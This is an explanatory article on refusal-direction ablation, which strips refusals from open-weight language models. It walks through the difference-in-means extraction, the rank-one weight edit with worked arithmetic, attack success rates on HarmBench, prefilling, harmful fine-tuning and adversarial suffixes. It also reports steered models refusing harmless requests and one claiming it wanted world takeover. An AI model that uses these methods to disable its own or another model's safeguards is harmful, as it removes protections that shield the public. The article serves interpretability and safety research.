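# Refusal-Direction Ablation: Removing Safety Training from Open-Weight Language Models

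## What does refusal training do, and what changes when a model's weights are public?

Refusal-direction ablation, popularly called abliteration, edits a language model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. People apply it to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, run and change. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in each of 13 chat models, refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

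### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. OpenAI pretrained its two gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, on trillions of tokens, and the larger model needed 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

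The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on conversations and tasks so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. Part of this work, safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Safety training mainly changes how the model responds and leaves most of its knowledge in place, so removing the refusals can be useful to an attacker.

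A typical refusal is short and formulaic. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." They describe traditional safety training as a yes-or-no decision about the prompt, in which the model should either comply fully or refuse outright. They show a weakness of this approach with two prompts given to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise, but refused the one that sounded more like it came from someone who wanted to set something off. Its decision depended more on how the request looked than on what the answer would contain.

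OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse using deliberative alignment. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the developer first gives a model a risky prompt along with the written policy for that kind of request, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model filters out the unsafe answers. The model being trained learns to produce the remaining answers from the prompt without the policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for refusing when it should.

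For GPT-5, OpenAI changed that reward. Yuan and colleagues score each answer for safety, $s$, and helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and set the reward to $r = h \cdot s$. The reward is zero for an unsafe answer and low for a curt refusal, which is safe but not very helpful. A model trained this way will often give general information and withhold the specifics. Such an answer is neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, which makes refusals harder to count.

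### Activations and directions

These chat models are transformers, which split text into tokens, turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and each vector holds 2,880 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for each token's vector as it passes through the layers.

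Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) processes each token's vector separately. Each part takes the current vector as its input and adds its output to that vector. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then in the notation of Arditi and colleagues

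$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so its contribution stays available to all later layers unless, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one of them actively cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A refusal therefore begins when tokens such as "I'm" and "sorry" get a high probability at the start of the answer.

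An activation is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. Some tokens are more informative about refusal than others. Chat software wraps the user's request in a fixed template, which puts a few marker tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer. Arditi and colleagues looked at the activations at these marker tokens, where the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply.

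An activation of 2,880 numbers is a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector $\hat{r}$ of length one, and the position of an activation $x$ along it is the dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In three dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A concept lies along a direction if this number is reliably high when the concept is present in the text and low when it is absent. One activation can have high values along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose vector may have high values along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and "symmetry".

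The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is older than chat models, and is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In 2013 researchers noticed that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The strong version is almost certainly false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many examples support the weak version, including refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

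But the weak version is also very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies the model, layer, definition of the concept and test data. One of their examples shows how much the definition matters. Researchers had trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello and tried to recover the state of the board from its activations with a linear probe, a classifier that computes little more than a weighted sum of the entries. The probe was 62 to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99% accurate when the discs were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's. The activations contained the information in both cases, but the first probe had been trained to detect the wrong concept.

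A successful probe does not show that the model uses the direction. To test that, a researcher has to add a vector along the direction to the activations, or subtract one, and see whether the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Claims about a refusal direction require the same kind of evidence.

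The architecture also does not guarantee that such interventions will work. Although each layer adds its output to the residual stream, adding or removing a vector need not have a simple, predictable effect on later layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains that a vector added at one layer changes the input of every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so their contributions change too. Whether steering along a direction works in a particular model therefore has to be determined by experiment.

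### Hosted models and open weights

Most people use AI models through a company's website or programming interface. The model runs on the company's machines, and users only exchange text with it. The company can therefore add safeguards beyond the model's own refusals, such as filtering inputs and outputs, limiting how fast users send requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. It can also undo an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and in some cases encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering that model, every existing copy would still work.

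Publishing the weights removes nearly all of the outer safeguards. A developer can release a filter alongside the model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that a safer version released later reaches only those who choose to install it, and a person who wants harmful answers has every reason to keep the old one. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that determined attackers could train the refusals away and that the company would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either, since the larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor and the smaller one runs in 16 GB of memory.

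The only remaining protection is whatever the developer has trained into the weights. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a J.P. Morgan Chase paper on defending against abliteration, assumes that the attacker has the weights and a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and can compute offline for as long as they like. If an edit at one layer fails, they can try another layer or a stronger edit. Nobody monitors these attempts, so no account gets suspended. The developer can act only once, before release, and never sees the prompts that the attacker will use. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence the developer chose and alters the attack to suit it.

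The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the danger comes from highly motivated malicious actors. Publishing weights also has benefits. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that became possible once DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published the weights of its R1 model. Research on the refusal direction also depends on access to the weights, because users can't inspect a model's activations through a chat interface.

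Clever prompts that talk a model out of refusing, known as jailbreaks, threaten hosted and open-weight models alike. Three other methods come up again and again in work on open weights:

- Harmful fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, until the earlier safety training no longer holds.
- A direct edit of the weights, of which abliteration is the best-known case, changes the parameters by calculation, without further training and without a single example of a harmful answer.
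- Prefilling leaves the weights alone and supplies the opening words of the model's answer, such as "I'm happy to help with that", so that the model carries on from there.

The harm a model can do without refusals is still limited by its abilities. OpenAI tried harmful fine-tuning on gpt-oss before releasing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this method as a way for adversaries to disable some of the model's safety behaviour. According to the model card, a version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI had trained for misuse still fell short of the company's "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risk.

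### How researchers measure refusal

The oldest measure of refusal is keyword matching, in which a program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little computation and is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether an answer without those phrases is harmful, or even coherent. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that receives the request and the answer and classifies the answer as a refusal or not. Either method can be used to measure residual refusal, the share of harmful test prompts that a model still refuses after someone has edited it.

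A harm score measures how fully an answer provides what the harmful request asked for. Brugere and colleagues obtain theirs from a classifier trained for the purpose. Arditi and colleagues instead used a "safety score" of 1 for each answer that a classifier labeled safe and 0 for each that it labeled unsafe. A low harm score does not by itself mean that a model is still refusing, because gibberish is also harmless.

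The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which an attack gets past refusal, usually as determined by a classifier. It depends a good deal on the test conditions. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues tested their weight edit on Meta's Llama 2 7B. The attack success rate was 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and 79.9% without it. On Alibaba's Qwen 7B the system prompt made little difference, with a rate of 79.2% with it and 74.8% without it. The lower Llama figure might be the fair one for a hosted model, because the company controls the system prompt, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete the prompt.

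All of these measures use harmful requests, so a model that declined everything would score very well on them. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. They prefer to test with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

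## How was the refusal direction found, and what shows that it causes refusal?

Researchers were steering models with vectors before anyone looked for a refusal direction. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner and colleagues made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts by subtracting one prompt's activation from the other's at a chosen layer. They then added the vector to the model's activations on new text. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged such differences over hundreds of pairs, which cancels most of the incidental differences between paired prompts.

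### Forerunners

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, ran 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions through Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model, to find a direction that tracks harm. They extracted the direction from the paired differences between activations, and could use a new instruction's position along it to classify the instruction as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy.

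Zou and colleagues then tried adversarial suffixes, nonsensical strings that an attacker adds to a request to stop the model from refusing. One suffix cut the share of harmful instructions that Vicuna refused from 99% to 16%, but the direction still separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. The model's activations could therefore mark a request as harmful even while the model complied with it. When the researchers amplified this harmfulness signal wherever it appeared, refusals under the suffix rose to 83%. They did not report removing the signal to prevent refusal.

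In *Red-teaming Language Models via Activation Engineering*, Nina Panickssery (2023), who also published under the name Rimsky, built a "refusal vector" from questions that were each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer. She then subtracted it from the activations of Llama 2 7B. She meant this as a safety test, reasoning that if a small change to the activations could produce bad behaviour, some prompt probably could too. The model began to describe stereotypes it normally declined to discuss, but its answers also became odd. When asked whether it wanted to take over the world, it said that it did, added "ahoy" and then called itself just a bot. Later work by Rimsky and colleagues found that steering against refusal changed the model's choices in multiple-choice questions but did not reliably make it write answers it would otherwise refuse to give.

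In *Refusal Mechanisms* (2023), written under Panickssery's mentorship, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso began by studying individual parts of Llama 2 7B. They gave the model requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", half naming a harmful object such as a bomb and half a harmless one such as a pie. They then used activation patching, which meant copying activations from a harmful run into a harmless run and checking whether the model refused. The attention part of each layer consists of many heads, which separately move information between tokens. Copying the outputs of just six heads was enough to make the model respond hesitantly to a request about pie. Doubling those outputs produced an outright refusal, which was still about pie and warned of food that could "promote unhealthy eating habits".

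But Llama 2 still refused strongly when Arditi switched off the six heads on harmful prompts, or replaced their outputs with those from harmless prompts. So although the heads could produce refusal, the model could also refuse without them.

### From a circuit to a direction

Arditi and colleagues originally looked for a full refusal circuit, but found only a rough outline and learned little from it. As they describe in an April 2024 forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they stopped asking which components produce refusal and looked for a feature in the residual stream, whichever components had written it there. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request lead to the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals of harmful requests, and inserting it should cause refusals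 of harmless ones. In a later review at the end of the post, the project's supervisor says the idea was a fallback of Arditi's.

To find a candidate direction, Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran each through the model and recorded the activations at the marker tokens after the request. For layer $l$ and marker token $i$, let $\mu_i^{(l)}$ be the mean activation over the harmful instructions and $\nu_i^{(l)}$ the mean over the harmless ones. The difference in means is

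$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and marker token, so a model with 32 layers and five marker tokens would have 160 candidates. The group tested each one on a separate validation set and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed. The chosen vector also had to cause refusals when added, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless instructions almost unchanged.

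They excluded candidates from the last layers, where activations are already close to the choice of the next word. A vector from those layers might only stop the model from producing tokens such as "I'm" and "sorry", and they wanted something earlier and more general. The vector chosen for each model, divided by its length, is that model's refusal direction $\hat{r}$.

The post also includes a visual check using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the models' activations, the first of these directions separated harmful from harmless instructions, and from a certain layer onwards it matched the difference in means. The post calls this strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional, but that seems too strong. Like a successful probe, the result shows that the two groups of prompts can be separated along one direction. The evidence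 about what causes refusal comes from changing the activations.

### Removing and adding the direction

Directional ablation replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x.$$

The dot product $\hat{r}^\top x$ is the position of $x$ along the refusal direction. Multiplying it by $\hat{r}$ gives the part of $x$ that lies along that direction. The formula subtracts this part and leaves the part perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ unchanged.

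An example with two-dimensional activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 5) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean has position 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 along this direction, and the harmless mean has position 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Ablation then gives

$$(4, 5) - 6.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12),$$
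$$(1, 1) - 1.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12).$$

Removing $\hat{r}$ makes the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts identical at the layer and token from which the direction came, because the two means differ only along $\hat{r}$. Individual prompts can still differ in other directions. A real model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so removing one preserves nearly all the information about what the user asked for.

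Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and every token. If they had removed it only once, a later layer could have written it back. In a comment on the post, Arditi said that ablation matters only in a narrow range of layers, and that the group applied it everywhere to keep the method simpler.

Activation addition is the reverse test. It adds the original difference in means, at its full length, to the activations at one layer:

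$$x' = x + r.$$

In the example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives (4, 5), which is the harmful mean. The activation of a harmless request is now where the activation of a harmful one would normally be.

Subtracting $r$ to stop refusal would move the harmful mean from (4, 5) to (1, 1), where harmless requests belong, but it would also move the harmless mean from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), far from anything the model normally computes. Subtraction makes the same shift however strongly the direction was present to begin with, whereas ablation removes only as much as is there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this fixed shift as a limitation of contrastive activation addition in general. Arditi said that the group's informal attempts at subtraction could not consistently prevent refusal and keep the model coherent. He tentatively suggested that some features,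 such as sentiment, vary by degrees in both directions, whereas refusal is closer to a switch, which one can turn off but not push below off.

### Why editing the weights has the same effect

Ablation at run time requires software that intervenes in the model's computation at every step, but editing the weights once achieves the same change.

Every contribution to the residual stream comes out of a matrix. The embedding matrix supplies each token's initial vector, and each attention part and each MLP part ends in a matrix $W$ that turns some internal vector $a$ into the output $Wa$ (some models also add a constant vector, which needs the same treatment). Removing the refusal direction from that output gives

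$$Wa - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top Wa = \left(W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W\right)a.$$

The bracket on the right contains only the weights and the direction, so anyone who has both can compute it in advance and store the result as a new matrix, $W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$. This applies the same arithmetic to each column of the matrix as to an activation. If a column of $W$ is (1, 2), its position along (0.6, 0.8) is 2.2, and subtracting 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which is perpendicular to the refusal direction. Once all the columns are perpendicular to it, the matrix's output has no component along that direction for any input.

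The residual stream is a sum of such outputs, so if none of them has a component along $\hat{r}$, neither does the stream at any layer. Arditi and colleagues use this to prove that the edited model and the run-time version are equivalent. Both start from the same initial vectors, so the first layer receives the same input and contributes the same output in each. The same then holds for every later layer, so the two versions compute the same answer to any prompt, apart from rounding.

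This is a rank-one edit, because the matrix subtracted from $W$ is the product of one column and one row. The edited model has the same size and structure as the original and runs in the same software. Arditi called the weight edit "just a nice trick" for implementing ablation, and it is mathematically equivalent to ablating the direction while the model runs. Its practical effect was to let people share the ablated model as a file.

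### What the experiments found

Arditi and colleagues published the full study as a preprint in June 2024 and at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

The ablation test used 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark whose ten categories include fraud, malware, disinformation and physical harm. The unmodified models refused most of these prompts. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models and made unsafe answers common.

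In the addition test, adding the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so this prediction also held across the models. In one example from the forum post, Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning because a list "would be unethical and potentially harmful". In another, its response to a question about why gamification matters in education warned that gamification can be addictive.

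Ablating the direction shows that it is necessary for most refusals, because the model largely stops refusing without it. Adding the direction shows that it is sufficient, because the model then refuses even harmless requests. The six heads in Llama 2 had passed only a test of sufficiency. Necessity is also what matters to an attacker who wants to remove a model's safety training, since making the model refuse harmless requests doesn't help them.

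Ablation left some refusals in place, so the direction is necessary only for most refusals of the kinds of request tested. It is sufficient to cause refusal, but other directions may be too. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* establishes that at least one such direction exists in each model. Whether it is the only one has since been disputed. *Minionese* (2026) cites later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

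The weight edit had a separate test on HarmBench, another public benchmark of harmful requests. The attack success rates for six models were as follows, with each model's default system prompt and without any:

| Model | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.9% |
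| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The Llama 2 rows show a large gap, which the system prompts may explain. Llama 2's default system prompt explicitly tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's is a single line without safety instructions. An edited Llama may therefore decline some requests because it is following the system prompt, through a mechanism that doesn't depend on the refusal direction. If so, the edit removed the model's trained tendency to refuse but not its ability to refuse when instructed to. This counts against the strongest interpretation of the result, that a model without the direction cannot refuse at all.

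These figures describe models released in 2023 and early 2024, and developers have changed their safety training since. The method of finding the direction is still in use. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same difference in means, ablation and addition to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that it compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones.

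### Side effects

An edit can also stop refusals by damaging the model so badly that it can barely do anything. To check for this, Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on standard tests of ability: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Scores barely changed. Llama 3 70B fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU, the largest drop on these three tests among the biggest models of each family, and gained half a point on GSM8K. Apart from Yi 34B and Qwen 7B, all the differences on these tests were small enough to be due to chance.

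TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that have a popular but false answer, was the exception. Accuracy on it fell consistently after the edit. Among the largest models of each family, the drop ranged from 1.0 point for Llama 2 70B to 3.5 points for Yi 34B. Arditi and colleagues point out that the questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models learn to refuse. They add that earlier researchers saw the same drop after removing safety training by fine-tuning.

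That explanation is plausible, but the drop is still a problem. If the refusal direction also helps a model avoid repeating conspiracy theories, then it affects more than refusal, and removing it makes the model somewhat less accurate on harmless questions. The multiple-choice tests may also miss damage that appears only in longer answers. The researchers acknowledged that every measure of coherence they used was flawed, and tried to compensate by using several.

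### How adversarial suffixes suppress the direction

If the direction controls refusal, it should also help explain how other attacks work. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one adversarial suffix on the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B. They took harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Then they measured how strongly the refusal direction appeared at the last token before the answer.

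The refusal direction appeared strongly for requests without a suffix and stayed strong with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, its strength fell to roughly the level seen for harmless requests. The random suffix was a control, showing that adding text to the end of a prompt does not have this effect on its own.

Arditi went through the prompt token by token and found where the signal was lost. In Qwen, as in other chat models of this type, each token can draw information only from the tokens before it, so a suffix cannot change the activations on the request that precedes it. The refusal direction remained clearly present in those activations, but it weakened at the marker tokens after the suffix, from which the model begins its answer.

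Attention heads carry information from the request to those marker tokens. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction at the last token and measured where they attended. These heads attended mainly to the harmful request, but adding the adversarial suffix shifted much of their attention to the suffix and greatly reduced their contribution to the refusal direction.

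This fits what Zou and colleagues had seen in Vicuna, where a suffix prevented refusals without hiding the harmfulness of the request. Arditi proposed using the finding to detect such attacks by checking for the direction at every token of the prompt, not just at the end. But the analysis covers only one suffix and one small model, and Arditi's group did not claim to explain adversarial suffixes in general.

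### What the direction means

The overlap with Zou and colleagues led to an argument over priority. A critic commenting on the forum post alleged that the work was the same as section 6.2 of *Representation Engineering*. Arditi apologised for omitting a section on related work and added one, but rejected the charge. He granted that causing refusals by adding a vector was not new. He claimed novelty for an intervention that consistently prevented refusals and kept the model coherent, tested across many models. The published results support him on that point. He also argued that the direction in Vicuna represented harmfulness rather than refusal, since it still worked when the model stopped refusing.

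It is much less clear what Arditi and colleagues' own direction represents. They found it by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, and the difference in means reflects whatever separates the two sets, whether harm, danger, an illegal subject or an accident of wording. The ablation and addition tests show how the direction affects the output but cannot show which concept it encodes, because removing either a "this is harmful" signal or a "refuse now" signal would stop the refusals.

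One of the group's additional experiments makes it more likely that the direction represents harmfulness. They applied the refusal direction from a chat model to the corresponding base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training, and found that harmful and harmless instructions already separated along it. Safety training had apparently not created the direction from scratch, and may have connected refusal to a distinction that the model had learned from ordinary text. However, in the suffix experiment, activation along the direction weakens at the end of the prompt just when refusals stop, as a refusal signal would. *Minionese* describes later work by Zhao and colleagues that may reconcile the two findings. They extracted one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it, and found that the two had separate effects.

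Arditi and colleagues do not establish what the refusal direction represents. They call it that because of what it does, and say that it might represent harm or danger, or something with no simple name. They present the study as proof that such a direction exists, and expect that better ways to extract it are possible. They also do not explain how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal, and they warn that the result might not extend to larger models or to other kinds of training.

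## Is refusal really governed by one direction?

Arditi and colleagues found, in each of their 13 models, a direction whose removal stops most refusals. They left open whether removing other directions would have the same effect, and whether a model uses the same mechanism when it declines to write malware as when it declines to transcribe a recording it cannot hear. Later work has measured the angle between directions, which shows whether they differ but not whether the difference affects what the model does. It has also searched for further directions, but finding them does not prove that the model normally uses them.

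### The affine account

The mildest correction keeps the single direction but changes which position along it counts as "no refusal". In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose point out that ablation sets an activation's position along the refusal direction to zero, as if zero meant "no refusal". But harmless prompts may not have a position of zero. In the earlier example, the harmful mean was (4, 5), the harmless mean was (1, 1) and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), so the harmless mean had position 1.4. Ablation moved both means to (0.16, −0.12), which is not where harmless prompts normally lie.

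Their edit removes the activation's own position along the direction and puts back that of the average harmless prompt, $\nu$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x + \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \nu + \alpha r.$$

Here $r$ is the full difference in means and $\alpha$ sets how much refusal the model should show. With $\alpha = 0$, the harmful mean becomes (0.16, −0.12) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 1), which is the harmless mean. With $\alpha = 1$, it returns to (4, 5). A function with a constant term like this is called affine, which explains the paper's title.

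Marshall and colleagues tried the affine edit on ten models. It made the most difference in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation reduced that model's output to digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit produced coherent text. Plain ablation disrupted Llama 2 much less, which is presumably why Arditi and colleagues did not encounter the problem. The affine edit did not control refusal perfectly either, and a more thorough method of erasing linear information often made the results worse. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether linear methods can fully erase refusal.

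### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction governs refusal. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the stepwise procedure also used to train neural networks, rather than averaging activations. They continued until adding the vector caused refusals and ablating it stopped them. The objective also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

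The resulting directions removed refusal about as well as the difference in means, with milder side effects. For example, Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA unedited, 52.8% with the difference in means ablated, and 56.7% with the new direction ablated. The difference in means, the usual estimate, is therefore one workable direction but not the least damaging one.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the cone they span is the set of all combinations

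$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from the zero vector. With $b_1$ = (1, 0) and $b_2$ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). In a refusal cone, every direction should control refusal in the way the single direction does.

To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and they declined faster in small models. Larger models may have more room for distinct directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in Qwen 2.5 14B but only 1,536 in the 1.5B model.

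It would be natural to read five perpendicular directions as five separate mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its position along $r$ untouched:

$$r^\top(x - vv^\top x) = r^\top x - (r^\top v)(v^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

But this holds only for the activation that was just edited. Later layers respond to the edit and may write less of $r$ into the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

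They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, based on cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions are independent if ablating either leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer examined. Several directions came close to passing and still affected refusal, but each was weaker on its own. The first had an attack success rate of roughly 36%, and later ones tended to do worse. Ablating them together in Gemma 2 2B worked better with each direction added and, with four, it worked better than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain, so the independent directions seem to capture different parts of refusal.

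The researchers acknowledge a weakness in their search. They optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which came from models steered with the difference in means. Gradient descent had thousands of numbers to adjust, so it might find many vectors that force a particular behaviour, including some the model never uses. One experiment provides evidence against this. An adversarial suffix could weaken the first independent direction, so at least that one responds to text in the prompt.

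### Several local directions

A difference in means also averages all harmful prompts into one point. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) instead represented them with several points, using a self-organizing map, a grid of points that move towards the crowded parts of a dataset during training. They then subtracted the average harmless activation from each point.

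Suppose the activations for harmful prompts cluster around (4, 5) and (6, 3), and those for harmless prompts around (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless centre from each harmful one gives two directions, (3, 4) and (5, 2), with a cosine similarity of about 0.85. Averaging the two harmful centres first gives a single direction, (4, 3), which lies between them and matches neither. Piras and colleagues conclude that refusal is better described as a manifold, a possibly curved region, than as one line. They used a single centre for the harmless prompts partly because those activations were so similar.

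Piras and colleagues call their directions universal because each affects refusal for all prompts, rather than one handling fraud and another malware. Together the directions resemble a cone, spread around a common axis. A method set to return several centres will do so even for a single round cloud of points, so the number of directions is weak evidence of curvature. The better evidence is that removing several directions suppressed refusal more effectively than removing one.

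### Recognising harm without refusing

All these studies looked for directions that control refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated refusal from the recognition of harm. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the marker tokens after the instruction clustered by whether the model refused. The two groupings did not always match.

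The marker tokens contribute to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, Llama 3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96%, and Llama 2 7B refused 85.3% instead of 100%. Steering along the harmfulness direction could also produce refusals, so the researchers could not distinguish it from the refusal direction by counting refusals. They instead designed a task in which they expected the two directions to push the model's reply opposite ways, and steering had that effect.

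If harm detection and refusal are separate, a model may still detect harm while it complies, as Vicuna did in Zou and colleagues' suffix experiment. Ablating the refusal direction would then leave the model able to detect harmful requests, but detecting one would no longer lead it to refuse.

Something similar can happen without any edit. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares hazardous questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form had a similarity below 0.04, close to that of harmless prompts, and the model answered them correctly about as often as questions it never refused. Disabling the attention heads that select the answer letter raised the probability of a refusal-like opening from under 1% to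 about 5%. The effect was small, but disabling random heads in the same layers did almost nothing. The evidence from Qwen3-8B was much weaker.

### Refusal across languages

Translation tests the same distinction, because it changes a request's wording but keeps its meaning. According to *Minionese*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal directions transfer across languages. In their account, some jailbreaks still work in translation because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

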